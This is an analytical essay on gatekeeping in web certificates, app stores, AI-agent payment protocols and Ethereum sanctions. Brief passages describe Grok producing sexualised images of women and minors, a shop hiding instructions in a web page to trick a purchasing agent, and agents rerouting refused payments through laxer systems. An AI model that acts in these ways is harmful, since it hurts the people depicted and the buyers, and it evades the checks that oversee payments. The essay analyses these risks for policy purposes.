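The European Union's eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic identification, provides for qualified website certificates that state the legal identity of a site's owner. Authorities in the member states approve the issuers. A revision adopted in 2024 requires browsers to recognise these certificates and display the identity. This requirement brought governments' power to approve issuers into conflict with browser makers' power to reject them.

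The digital rights group EFF objected that browsers would have to accept and keep trusting approved issuers even if those issuers failed the browsers' own security requirements. Browsers had previously removed issuers after governments used them to intercept traffic, and opponents feared that the new law would let a government block such a removal. European Signature Dialog (2023), which spoke for European providers, replied that browsers should not impose their own policies over EU rules that protect citizens. Its members stood to gain from recognition, but it raised a fair question about who should set the rules, since no European voter chose Google's root program.

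The two sides already agreed about most issuers. Bozho's tech blog's *eIDAS 2.0, QWACs And The Security Of The Web* counted 146 certificates belonging to approved issuers, 115 of which were in at least one root store. The conflict was over cases such as the French issuer Certinomis, which Mozilla had dropped but which remained on the EU's list.

The final law is a compromise. Browser makers remain free to decide how to secure connections, so a browser could display the owner's identity from a qualified certificate while relying on its own list to secure the connection. Browser makers may also take precautions against particular certificates if they have substantiated security concerns, but they must notify the authorities, who can investigate and ask them to lift the precautions.

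Mozilla has begun to comply. In 2026, the Mozilla developer keeler's *enable QWACs by default on desktop* switched on support for qualified certificates in Firefox 153, and the proposed release note says Firefox verifies and displays them in accordance with eIDAS. Browser makers have also kept their power over European issuers so far. Chrome acted against Netlock, Izenpe and Firmaprofesional after the revision passed, and Firmaprofesional accepted its removal without invoking eIDAS in its public report. A harder test would be another case like Certinomis, where a browser maker considers an issuer unsafe but the regulator, after investigating, asks for the restrictions to be lifted.

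## Phone app stores before and after rivals were let in

Until March 2024, Apple decided which apps nearly every iPhone owner could install. If Apple refused an app, its developer could build a website or an Android version, but had no other authorised way to reach ordinary iPhone users. A European Union law then made Apple admit rival stores. This made a scarce bottleneck more contestable, so we can compare how Apple acts as a gatekeeper with and without competitors.

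### What app review catches

Apple reviews every new app and every update before publishing it. Staff and machine-learning software look for malware, hidden features, copied apps, false descriptions and breaches of Apple's content rules. A developer can fix a rejected app and submit it again. According to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, the company reviewed 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected 2.09 million, or 23%.

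These are Apple's own figures, and the total is a poor measure of safety. Apple recorded 1.35 million rejections under "Performance", which includes crashes and unfinished apps, and only 151,159 under "Safety". Other categories protect users too. For example, Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) counts more than 443,000 rejections for privacy violations. But rejections can't show what share of harmful apps Apple blocks, because nobody knows how many harmful apps it approved.

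In 2025 Apple found and removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as ordinary games or utilities, such as a puzzle or a calculator, and then changed to commit financial fraud. A check before publication can't stop an app that becomes fraudulent afterwards, and Apple concedes in its security documentation that the store's measures alone "can never be perfect". The $2.2 billion is the value of payments that Apple blocked, so much of it may have little to do with app review.

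The figures don't measure false refusals well either. Apple approved 387,087 submissions after first rejecting them, but some of their developers had fixed a real fault and others may have done nothing wrong. Developers appealed against 26,305 removals, and Apple restored 423 apps, or 1.6%. Apple says the rate is low because most of the apps in these appeals were illegal or fraudulent. That may be true, but Apple was judging appeals against its own decisions, and developers had no second store through which to reach most of the world's iPhone users.

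A sole gatekeeper also gives governments a single company to pressure. Apple removed 2,045 apps on government demand in 2025, 1,213 of them in Russia. The apps stayed available in other countries, but iPhone users in Russia had no other authorised store to get them from.

### Android's open door, and Google's new lock

Owners of phones that run Android, Google's operating system, have long been able to install rivals to Google's own store, Google Play, or download apps directly from websites. Despite this apparent contestability, a US jury found in December 2023 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly over the distribution of Android apps, in a case brought by Epic Games, the maker of the game *Fortnite*. Most people use the store that comes with the phone. A developer that Google Play refuses can easily offer its app elsewhere, but any harm the app does is limited if few users follow,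 just as few of vDOS's PayPal customers followed it to Bitcoin.

Google says its own analysis found over 50 times more malware in apps from the open internet than in apps on Google Play. This is some evidence that Google's checks work, but the comparison covers downloads from across the internet, so it is weak evidence about a rival store that checks apps carefully.

In August 2025 Google moved to close part of the gap by announcing that developers would have to prove their identity before people could install their apps on Android phones that carry Google's services, even if the apps came from another store or a website. The requirement was to start in September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and from 2027 in other countries. Google checks who the developer is but not what the app does. A developer expelled for spreading malware can usually return easily under a new name,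 and the identity check makes this harder.

The plan also hurts some honest developers, such as those who write tools for evading censorship and need to stay anonymous. When people objected, Google promised to let experienced users install apps from unverified developers after extra warnings. Even with this exception, the plan makes Google a gatekeeper over the rival stores that Android has always allowed.

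### What Apple kept and what it gave up

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Apple to let people install other companies' apps and app stores. Apple may take security measures only if they are strictly necessary and proportionate to protect the device and its operating system. According to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the Commission designated the first gatekeepers in September 2023, and they had six months to comply.

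Every iPhone app in the EU still has to pass a baseline Apple check called Notarization, whichever store offers it. According to Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union*, automated tools and human reviewers check that an app contains no known malware, works as promised and doesn't expose users to egregious fraud. An app also can't promote physical harm or secretly collect sensitive data. But Apple can no longer apply its content and commerce rules to apps that people get outside its App Store.

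| | Apple's App Store | Authorised rival store in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks for malware and serious fraud | Apple | Apple, and the store if it chooses |
| Who sets the content rules | Apple | The store |
| Can Apple stop known malware from launching? | Yes | Yes |
| Apple's commission on digital sales from October 2026 | 10% to 26% | 5% |

An app therefore has to pass every gate's malware check, but only one gate's content check. A lax store can carry an app that Apple considers obscene, but not one that Apple has identified as malware.

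The first rival stores soon used this freedom. AltStore PAL opened in April 2024 with two apps, one of them an emulator for playing old Nintendo games. Apple had long kept such emulators out of its own store, but it began to allow them worldwide that month. The rule it relaxed had little to do with safety. In February 2025, AltStore PAL added Hot Tub, a pornography app. Apple had notarized the app because EU law left it little choice, but it objected that such apps endangered users, especially children.

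Epic opened its own store in the EU in August 2024 with *Fortnite* and other games, according to Ammon News' *Alternative app stores available in EU and elsewhere*. Setapp Mobile, which offered dozens of apps for one subscription, has already closed. The Commission says rival stores keep expanding their range, but it said this while reviewing the success of a law it enforces.

### Whether iPhone users became less safe

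There is little independent evidence on malware or fraud in the EU's authorised stores. *Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit* (2026), a study of Iranian app stores for the iPhone, notes that researchers have studied third-party stores much less on the iPhone than on Android. The best large study covers unofficial stores, which existed before the law and don't need Apple's permission.

*iOSModZoo* found 89 of these unofficial markets and followed the nine most popular sources of modified apps for 11 months. Pirated copies of paid apps made up 29% of the modified apps. Three of the markets alone reported 1.12 billion downloads. The markets may have exaggerated, but Apple evidently never had complete control over the iPhone. Apple says that in one month of 2026 it blocked 2.9 million attempts to install or launch apps from illicit sources, excluding the authorised stores.

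The EU's law is not responsible for everything that happens in unofficial stores. heise online reports that the security company Jamf warned about one called Flekst0re, which uses technical tricks to get apps onto iPhones and creates security gaps as a result. The authorised route was more cumbersome, and heise counted six steps before a user could install Epic's store. Making that route easier might draw some people away from the unofficial stores.

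Trusted Future, an advocacy group, argues that the law created a "backdoor for harmful apps". This is plausible for harmful content, because a store with weaker rules can now accept apps that Apple refuses. To support the claim for malware, someone would have to show that malicious apps pass Notarization and then survive longer in rival stores than in Apple's. Apple does have one advantage in the data its store collects on a huge number of apps. *"Security vs. Interoperability" Arguments* (2025) suggests that sharing such data would help across app stores, including Google Play. Rival stores would also benefit from knowing which apps Apple had rejected, as company B would in the worked example.

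Other countries have begun to follow the EU. Japan's law on smartphone software took full effect in December 2025 and opened the iPhone to rival stores there. In June 2026, after an agreement with Brazil's competition regulator, Apple announced changes that allow rival stores and other ways to pay in that country. Apple warned that the changes created new privacy and security risks, and said it had worked to reduce them. If Japan and Brazil publish comparable malware figures from before and after the change, they could provide the evidence that the EU lacks.

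### Undressing apps in both official stores

If scarcity made gatekeepers strict, Apple's store should be stricter than Google's. Apps that turn a photograph of a woman into a sexualised image are a useful test, because the person harmed is usually not the person using the app. Apple has a commercial reason to look for malware, since an iPhone owner who finds it may buy a different phone next time, but the woman in the photograph may never learn which app someone used.

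Apple and Google both prohibit apps that digitally undress people in photos, but in January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified 47 in Apple's store and 55 in Google's, including 38 in both. The project, part of a non-profit watchdog, searched the stores for words such as "nudify" and tested the apps with AI-generated pictures of fictional women. It also tested apps from a list supplied by the news channel CNBC. The apps had been downloaded 705 million times in total, but many were general image editors and some only put women in bikinis, so the number of people who used them for abuse is unknown.

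A second investigation in April, the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, allows a closer comparison because researchers entered the same seven search terms in both stores and tested the top ten results for each. Of the apps they found, 18 of 46 in Apple's store (39%) and 20 of 49 in Google's (41%) could undress women or show them scantily clad.

With so few apps, the test could have missed a difference of 15 or 20 percentage points. There was also a hint in January that the iPhone was stricter, when one app refused to show a woman topless in its iPhone version but did so in its Android version. Google Play is also not a typical competitive gatekeeper, given the jury's verdict. Still, the overall results don't suggest that Apple's tighter control made it stricter.

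The problem also extends well beyond a few apps. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reports that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores. These apps put one person's face on another's body. The researchers found that 109 could create nude images of people without their consent, and another 16 refused only some of the attempts. Eric Zeng, one of the researchers, said that neither the developers nor Apple and Google were taking the necessary precautions.

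The cost of checking can't be the whole explanation. The Tech Transparency Project found many of the apps by searching the stores for obvious words. In three of the searches on Apple's store, the first result was an ad for an undressing app, and Apple controls all the advertising there. Both stores also suggested search terms that led to more of these apps, and 31 of the apps were rated suitable for minors.

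Greed doesn't explain much either. The apps in the January report had earned $117 million over their lifetimes. Even if Apple and Google had taken the full 30% commission on all of it, they would have received about $35 million between them, which is trivial for companies of their size. Neglect seems more likely, since neither company was losing many customers over these apps, and a monopolist may choose low quality even when its customers would value something better.

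Publicity had more effect than competition. After the January report, Apple said it had removed 28 of the apps and warned other developers, and Google removed 31. When the researchers returned in April, two apps that had produced nude images in January no longer did, though they still put women in bikinis. Apple then removed another 15 apps and Google another seven. A scarce gatekeeper can act quickly and widely once it decides to, but in this case outsiders had to point out apps that could be found with the store's own search engine.

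### The threat to remove Grok

Apple's best-known test that winter involved one large app, the social network X. In January 2026, X's users were getting its AI chatbot, Grok, to undress women, and in some cases minors, in photographs. Three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps until X's owner, Elon Musk, dealt with the problem (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). Neither company removed them, and to critics, the stores seemed to enforce their rules only against small developers.

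Apple had acted in private. According to MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026), Apple found that X and Grok both broke its rules, demanded a plan for moderating content, and judged the developers' first fix insufficient. Apple told the senators in a letter, quoted in Mediaite's *Apple Threatened to Drop Elon Musk’s Grok From App Store*, that X then "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok did not. Apple rejected Grok's next version too, threatened to remove the app, and approved it after further changes.

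By April, Grok's own app refused to undress the women in the researchers' pictures. It is hard to know how much Apple contributed to this, because authorities in Britain, the EU and California had opened investigations, and X had announced its own restrictions before the end of January. But a threat of removal from the iPhone probably helped, because a company with X's ambitions cannot easily do without iPhone users.

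The fix did not cover other apps that used Grok. One such app in Apple's store sent its users' pictures to Grok's maker, xAI, and did produce a topless image when the researchers asked for one. Its developer said he had no idea Grok could create such images, and tightened his settings. Apple had policed the famous app, but a user refused there could install this lesser-known one and get the same service. Grok also works in a web browser, where Apple's store rules do not apply.

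### Security that also protects fees

The senators said that Apple's response would test the company's own arguments. Apple has long argued that people are safer if it controls which apps they can install, and part of this is surely right. An iPhone owner can't inspect an app for malware, and Notarization sets a minimum standard that apps from every store must meet. But Apple's control also protects its commission, and the company has defended measures that do much more to protect that commission than to keep people safe.

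Apple's ban on telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere is a clear case. Even a developer with an impeccable app couldn't mention that a subscription cost less on its website. The EU fined Apple €500 million for such restrictions in April 2025, as Fortune (2025) reports. Developers in the EU who were allowed to link to outside offers still had to pay Apple a commission, which didn't make their websites safer for customers. The commission was between 10% and 17% of the resulting digital sales, according to *"Security vs. Interoperability" Arguments*.

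US courts have drawn a similar distinction. In Epic's case against Apple, a federal judge accepted in 2021 that security was a legitimate reason for Apple to control app distribution, but ordered it to let developers direct customers to other ways of paying. In April 2025 she found that Apple had wilfully disobeyed the order. It had charged a commission of up to 27% on purchases made through outside links, and had shown customers full-screen warnings designed to put them off. An appeals court upheld most of her decision that December, though it allowed for Apple to charge some commission.

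Some restrictions could serve either purpose. To run a rival store in the EU, a company has had to show Apple that it is financially sound, for instance with a $1 million letter of credit. This keeps out fraudsters who would set up briefly and disappear, but also small honest competitors. From October 2026, Apple accepts several easier proofs, such as an audit by a licensed accountant or funding from an established investor. Apple could relax the requirement while keeping Notarization, which suggests that the old requirement was stricter than security needed.

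In its August 2026 announcement, Apple says that the new terms resolve its disagreements with the Commission over business terms and rival distribution. The terms also give Apple a financial reason to make app review less burdensome. At the standard rates, Apple earns €26 from a €100 digital purchase made through its own store and payment system, but only €5 from one made through a rival store. A developer who finds app review slow or arbitrary can now move to a rival store, which would reduce Apple's income by €21 for each €100 purchase.

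For an app that Apple refuses outright, however, the pressure is weaker than in the worked example, where the strict company earned nothing from a client that left. If a rival store accepts the app and sells €100 of digital goods through it, Apple still collects its €5, whereas before the law it would have collected nothing. Keeping a strict content rule therefore costs Apple slightly less than it did before.

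## Payment systems for AI agents

An AI agent can pay by card or in stablecoins, which are digital tokens that a company promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar each. A card payment passes through the buyer's bank, the card network and the seller's bank, and any of them can refuse it. A stablecoin payment moves between two accounts, called wallets, on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. No bank has to approve it. An agent with both a card and a wallet can try one if the other is refused, provided the seller accepts both.

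### Cards for agents

Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help shops tell a customer's agent from a malicious bot. The agent signs its request to the shop with a private key, and the shop checks the signature against a directory of agents that Visa has approved. If the check fails, the shop can turn the agent away. The payment is separate from the protocol and goes through Visa's network like any other card payment, usually with a token, a substitute card number that Visa can restrict to one agent.

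Both the buyer's bank and Visa can decline the payment. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Visa is making its directory of agents and an "Agent Score" part of this decision, and describes the network as becoming "an active gatekeeper".

Mastercard Agent Pay also relies on registered agents and tokens. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Mastercard began letting people give an agent a virtual card. The cardholder can limit how much the agent spends and where, or require it to ask before each purchase. A separate record, called Verifiable Intent, shows who authorised the agent and what it was allowed to buy. The spending limits can stop a payment, while the record mainly helps settle disputes afterwards.

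Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) carries this kind of record from one company to another. The user signs a mandate that everyone who handles the payment can check. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper by Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), explains that a mandate states who the agent is, what it may do, and within what limits. For example, a mandate might let an agent spend up to $200 on printer paper this week. The bank or shop could then see why a request to pay $250, or to buy headphones, falls outside it.

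OpenAI and Stripe, a payment company, designed the Agentic Commerce Protocol for purchases inside ChatGPT. Stripe issues a token that works only at one shop and up to a set amount, so the agent never sees the card number. The shop decides whether to accept the order and then charges the card in the usual way. Davidovic and Tourpe report that OpenAI began charging a 4% fee on these sales in early 2026. By March, however, OpenAI was retreating from this checkout feature, according to a report in The Information cited by Forkast.

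### Payments inside a web request

In 1997 the web's engineers reserved an error code, 402, for pages that require payment, but the code went almost unused because card fees made small payments uneconomic. The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in May 2025, uses this code. A purchase with x402 has five steps.

1. The agent asks a server for something that costs money, such as a database search.
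2. The server replies with code 402, its price and the wallet to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer that amount, usually in USDC, a stablecoin issued by the American company Circle.
4. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks it, submits it to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.
5. Once the payment has gone through, the server delivers what the agent asked for.

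TRM Labs' *Who's Actually Paying?* points out that nobody reviews a payment after the agent signs it and before the facilitator submits it. TRM Labs sells compliance software, so it has a commercial interest in pointing out this gap, but its description fits the protocol. A person or company can still limit the agent beforehand, for instance by putting only $20 in its wallet.

Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) in March 2026, with contributions from Visa. MPP uses the same error code, but the buyer's software deals with the seller's without a facilitator. An agent that makes many small purchases can open a session and pay continuously, according to Dune, a blockchain data company. MPP also accepts ordinary money through Stripe's tokens, so which parties can refuse a payment depends on how the agent pays.

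### Who can refuse

| System | Who can refuse | What they can check | Who bears a fraudulent payment | Other ways to pay after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol, with a Visa card | Shop, both banks, Visa | Agent's identity, user's instructions, spending limit, fraud, sanctions | Usually a bank or the shop if a thief made the payment; unclear if the agent exceeded its instructions | Another card, or a wallet if the shop accepts one |
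| Mastercard Agent Pay | Shop, both banks, Mastercard | Agent's identity, user's mandate, spending limit, permitted shops, fraud, sanctions | As with Visa | As with Visa |
| Google's AP2 | Any company that reads the mandate | Agent's identity, user's mandate and spending limit; sanctions checks depend on the payment method | Depends on the payment method, with the mandate as evidence | Any other method the seller accepts |
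| OpenAI and Stripe's protocol | Shop, Stripe, both banks, card network | The token's shop and amount, fraud, sanctions | As with other card payments | The shop's own website, or another agent |
| x402 with USDC | Seller, facilitator, Circle | Signature, amount and balance; sanctions if the facilitator screens for them; a mandate only if AP2 is added | Usually the payer | Another facilitator, or a card if the seller accepts one |
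| MPP | Seller, and whoever controls the payment method | Signature and amount; other checks depend on the method | Depends on the method | Another method the seller accepts |

The Trusted Agent Protocol and AP2 mainly carry proof, while x402 and MPP mainly carry bills and payments. None of these protocols sets a standard for how strict its users should be. Two banks can read the same mandate and reach different decisions, so we can infer little from a protocol's popularity about how many harmful payments its users stop.

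Better proof also solves only part of the problem. A mandate can show that the marketing firm told its agent to buy the file of customer records. That protects the firm from an agent that spends its money without permission, but it doesn't protect the people whose records are in the file.

### A small market with several ways through

The most careful public count of these payments comes from a report that Visa commissioned, using data from the analytics firm Artemis up to 21 April 2026. According to Visa's summary of the report, *Agentic payments from the ground up*, x402 had handled about $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions since its launch, excluding test payments and trades that people made with themselves to inflate activity. MPP had handled about $25,000 over 115,000 transactions in its first few weeks.

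The summary puts the average payment on both systems at a fraction of a cent, but its totals imply about 14 cents for x402 and 22 cents for MPP. Visa's argument still holds, because a fixed card fee of 30 cents would exceed either average.

Other counts vary widely. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) searched for facilitators' addresses and found about 120 million x402-related transactions on the Base and Solana blockchains. Dune counts about 144 million transactions in total, worth $35 million. In December 2025, one enthusiast put x402's volume at $600 million a year, and Live Bitcoin News' *x402 Payment Volume Reaches 600 Million* repeated the claim. That figure is 40 times what Visa and Artemis counted for nearly all of x402's first year, so the speculation in late 2025 probably inflated it.

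x402 activity was still small in August 2026. Cryptopolitan (2026) reports that x402 carried about $368,000 on 17 August: $191,816 on Base, $91,715 on Solana, $50,785 on Algorand and $33,633 on Polygon. The average payment was just under 4 cents. Card payments by agents started even more slowly. Visa (2025) reported "hundreds" of completed agent payments in December 2025, when x402 had already handled tens of millions.

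Cards cost too much for purchases of a few cents, so they hardly compete with stablecoins there. But payments above $1 rose from 49% of x402's value in early 2025 to about 95% a year later, according to Chainalysis figures in crypto.news' *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*, and cards could handle many of these. Because a few large payments can make up most of the value even when the average payment is tiny, the average understates how much stablecoins overlap with cards.

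The payment methods a seller accepts matter more than those an agent can use. Most ordinary shops take cards and not USDC, so an agent buying shoes still depends on the card networks. A data broker that expects banks to turn its customers away has a strong reason to accept stablecoins as well. The market is therefore probably most contestable where both the buyer and the seller want to avoid a strict gatekeeper.

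There seem to be no published figures on how often agents retry refused payments through another payment system, so the diversion share is unknown. Researchers could estimate it by giving agents a card and a wallet, blocking some purchases on the card, and recording what the agents do next.

### Convergence and the fight over standards

Visa expects cards and stablecoins to become "more like parts of the same system", and there is good evidence for this. MPP accepts both, AP2 has an extension for x402, and Visa and the blockchain company Alchemy have produced a virtual card for agents. In July 2026 the x402 Foundation began work under the Linux Foundation (2026), with 40 members including Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Stripe, Coinbase and Circle. The foundation intends x402 to carry card payments as well as stablecoins.

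Other accounts describe a contest over standards. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) calls x402 one of at least two standards competing to become the default for payments between machines. Phil Bruno of the payments company ACI Worldwide told Sataua that the card companies were engaged in a "land grab", and argued that they could keep the resulting business for decades if they set the standards.

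Both can be right, because companies often share a message format and compete over everything else. Stripe co-created MPP and is also a leading member of the x402 Foundation, which suggests that it wants to be paid whichever standard wins. Visa also benefits from the view that cards will remain part of every future system. In July, its chief executive told analysts that he expected agents to enlarge Visa's market, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Expands Money Movement as Card Spending Accelerates*.

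A shared format could worsen safety. If one piece of software can offer a seller Visa, Mastercard and USDC in the same exchange, an agent can switch from Visa to USDC with almost no effort. This lowers the switching cost and probably raises the diversion share. Sharing refusals between companies would counter this, but none of the six systems appears to require it.

The x402 Foundation could in theory become an upper gatekeeper, like the browser makers whose approval web certificate issuers need. But the Linux Foundation's announcement describes a body that develops an open protocol and mentions no power to expel lax facilitators. Anyone can use an open payment protocol without its foundation's approval.

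### Coinbase's lead and how quickly it shrank

Coinbase invented x402, runs a large facilitator and operates Base, the blockchain that carries about half of the money paid through x402. In late 2025, its facilitator looked like the bottleneck. Live Bitcoin News estimated that it handled more than half of x402's volume that December.

But within weeks a rival called Dexter was handling about half of daily transactions, and Coinbase only a quarter to a third, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Coinbase, Dexter, PayAI and Daydreams Lead x402 Transactions*. These estimates are rough, and one may measure the value of payments while the other measures their number. Still, facilitators are clearly contestable, since four of them had each processed more than 10 million transactions by then, and Dune attributes most of the recent activity to Dexter and another company, Virtuals Protocol.

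The seller chooses the facilitator, which creates the same conflict of interest as in emissions tests and credit ratings. Stablecoin Insider's *How to Choose an x402 Facilitator for USDC (2026)* treats the screening of buyers as something the seller can configure, and compares facilitators on screening, fees and supported networks. Sellers can also check payments themselves instead of using a facilitator. An honest seller may well want screening, because it could face penalties for taking money from a sanctioned buyer, but a seller of stolen records can leave it off.

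If Coinbase's facilitator refused to serve the data broker, the broker could therefore move to Dexter or verify its own payments, and the purchasing agent might not detect the change. Some facilitators could also loosen their checks to attract sellers, although nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

Coinbase has more lasting power as the operator of Base, because it decides which transactions go into that blockchain and in what order. TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026) objects that x402 relies on a network Coinbase controls. TFTC favours Bitcoin, but the dependence is real, and it is easy to miss because there is a choice of facilitators. Sellers still have alternatives, since x402 also works on Solana and other networks.

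### Circle's power to freeze USDC

USDC is harder to avoid. x402 can carry other currencies, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) says x402 payments are in practice made in USDC. The program that runs USDC rejects any transfer to or from a wallet on its blocklist, whichever facilitator submits it, so Circle is an upper gatekeeper for all USDC payments made through x402.

Circle's refusal is also more severe than a bank's. If a bank declines a card payment, the buyer can still spend the money elsewhere, but when Circle blocks a wallet, the USDC inside can't move and no rival can release it. This makes freezing a good way to hold stolen funds until a court decides who owns them, but it also means a mistaken freeze does more harm than a mistakenly declined payment.

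Freezing is a seriously weak check on individual purchases, though, because Circle can see the two wallets and the amount, but the blockchain doesn't record what the agent bought. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* explains that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer made with the same kind of authorisation. So Circle couldn't tell a payment for stolen records from a payment for weather data unless someone told it who owned the wallet.

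The owner can also use a new wallet. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) warns researchers not to confuse wallets with the people behind them, because one operator may control many paying and receiving wallets. If Circle blocks the broker's wallet after a complaint, the broker can ask for the next payment at another address. It loses only what was in the blocked wallet, which will be little if it empties its wallets every hour.

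Sellers could also switch to another stablecoin. Ripple, a member of the x402 Foundation, already supports x402 payments in its own stablecoin, RLUSD, and in the cryptocurrency XRP. RLUSD's issuer can freeze it. XRP has no issuer that could do this, but its price fluctuates, so a seller would have to accept some risk or convert the money quickly.

### Tornado Cash and the blocks that let it through

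At the opposite extreme, no gatekeeper's refusal is final. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes users' cryptocurrency to make it hard to trace. North Korean hackers had laundered money through it, but people who only wanted privacy used it too. Circle, the company that issues USDC, immediately blocked the sanctioned wallets and froze about $75,000 in USDC. But Tornado Cash's programs kept running, and people could still use them with other currencies.

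The parties that assembled Ethereum's blocks determined whether sanctioned transactions went through. Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds and picks a validator at random to propose each one. Most validators buy a finished block from a specialist builder through an intermediary called a relay. A builder or relay can leave out sanctioned transactions, but these stay in the queue, and another party may include them in the next block.

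At first, relays that promised to comply with the sanctions supplied more than 80% of the blocks from builders, according to *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023). Their share later fell, and all of them let some sanctioned transactions through. Researchers who measured Ethereum's blocks as a whole in 2023 attributed 46% to parties that intended to exclude sanctioned transactions, and found that these transactions waited 85% longer on average.

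Widespread refusal had little effect because it only delayed transactions. If a share c of blocks excludes a transaction and each block's proposer is chosen independently, the transaction waits an average of 1/(1 − c) blocks.

| Share of blocks that exclude the transaction | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 block, or 12 seconds |
| 46% | 1.85 blocks, or 22 seconds |
| 80% | 5 blocks, or 1 minute |
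| 99% | 100 blocks, or 20 minutes |
| 100% | It never goes through |

At 46%, the formula gives a wait 85% longer than normal, the same increase the researchers measured. The match is partly luck, since real waits also depend on fees and how busy the network is. Blockworks' *Is Ethereum Censorship a Concern Post-Merge?* reports that Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, gave the figure for 80% in August 2022.

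These gates operate in parallel, and their diversion share is almost 100% because the network automatically retries a refused transaction without any action by the sender. Raising the share of strict blocks from 80% to 99% adds only 19 minutes to the delay. Raising it from 99% to 100% matters more than all the earlier increases, because a transaction is stopped only if every gate refuses it.

The delay still did some harm, because a waiting transaction is more exposed to a "sandwich" attack, in which someone sees a pending purchase, buys first to push up the price, and sells right after the purchase goes through. The sanctions probably also deterred many people from using Tornado Cash at all.

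In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning Tornado Cash, because nobody owns or controls programs that cannot be changed. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. If a single company had controlled Ethereum's blocks, then for more than two years it could have shut out both the hackers and the people who wanted privacy, based on an order that a court later rejected. Ethereum's weak gatekeeping protected lawful users from that mistake but also let the hackers' money through.

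Some blockchains are less open. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) explains that on BNB Smart Chain, which the cryptocurrency exchange Binance launched, only approved builders may offer blocks, so they can filter out transactions before they reach a validator. Base is even more concentrated because only Coinbase orders its transactions. A user can get around Coinbase by submitting a transaction through Ethereum, but this may take hours, which is too slow for an agent buying a database search.

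Ethereum's developers are trying to weaken its gatekeepers further. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) observes that no one can delay a transaction for long as long as control of the blocks often passes between independent parties. It proposes a rule under which a builder could leave out a transaction once, but the next block would have to include it or the builder would lose the entire reward. The rule would protect people from unjust refusals, but it would also make it impossible to stop a payment that nearly everyone agreed was harmful.

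### Where the IMF paper puts control

Davidovic and Tourpe divide an agent's payment into three layers. In the first, the agent works out what to buy and from whom. The second checks the proposed payment against the user's mandate, spending limits, sanctions lists and other rules. The third moves the money and makes the payment final. They want to keep AI's unpredictable judgement in the first layer and use fixed rules in the other two, so that the same request always gets the same answer.

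On this plan the gatekeeper is a set of rules, and an agent that reasons about each request would only advise. In practice, the rules can depend on a model's output. The paper describes a Visa tool that scores payments within milliseconds so that they can be approved, declined or flagged automatically. A fixed rule declines every payment above a certain score, but a statistical model produces the score, so much of the decision depends on the model. Machines have influenced card approvals since at least the 1980s, when American Express had an expert system for authorising credit.

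The bigger difficulty is that an agent may have several second layers to choose from, because the three layers are sequential only within a single payment system. Davidovic and Tourpe describe payments that fail the check as rejected or sent back to the agent for revision. An honest agent might then find a cheaper supplier. Another could send the identical request through a different payment system with different rules.

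This could happen without anyone intending to evade a check. According to the paper, agents that send money abroad will compare routes by cost, fees and past performance, and choose the most efficient. If "performance" includes how often payments succeed, a route that refuses more payments will look worse, and the agent will learn to avoid it. Strict payment companies would then lose business, even from customers who had never asked for laxer checks. A company using such an agent could prevent this by telling it not to retry payments refused on suspicion of wrongdoing, but the agent would need to know why each payment had failed.

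Davidovic and Tourpe recommend that a person approve large or risky payments first. They also want "kill switches" that can interrupt agents when something goes wrong. They would distribute control of these among several parties, because a single switch could fail or let an attacker halt everyone's payments. This is sensible, but the parties would have to coordinate, or an agent that one of them stopped could keep operating through another.

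### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong

Suppose a company's agent has a credit card and permission to spend up to $500 on an office chair. If a thief steals the card token and uses it, the law is fairly clear. US federal rules limit a cardholder's loss from unauthorised credit card use to $50, and a bank or shop bears the rest.

It is much less clear who bears the loss if the agent misreads the request and buys three stools for $450. The cardholder authorised the agent, and the purchase was within the limit. Davidovic and Tourpe note that existing rules make it hard to separate unauthorised use from a user's own negligence when an agent invents something and misdirects the money. A fraudulent shop could also hide instructions in its web page that trick the agent into buying the wrong thing. Visa says the loss could fall on the user, the company running the agent, the company that built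 the model or the merchant, but doesn't choose between them.

Mastercard promises the same protection for agents' purchases as for other card purchases. But when Sataua asked who would be responsible if an agent bought something outside its instructions, Mastercard referred to its Verifiable Intent record and didn't name anyone. The record would be useful evidence that the buyer had asked for a chair, but someone would still have to decide who pays for the stools the agent bought.

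With x402, the company would normally bear the loss in all of these cases. The transfer is final, and there is no equivalent of a chargeback, in which a card buyer's bank takes the money back from the seller. The company would have to persuade the seller to refund the money, or get Circle to freeze it before the seller moved it. Facilitators therefore have less reason than banks to look for fraud.

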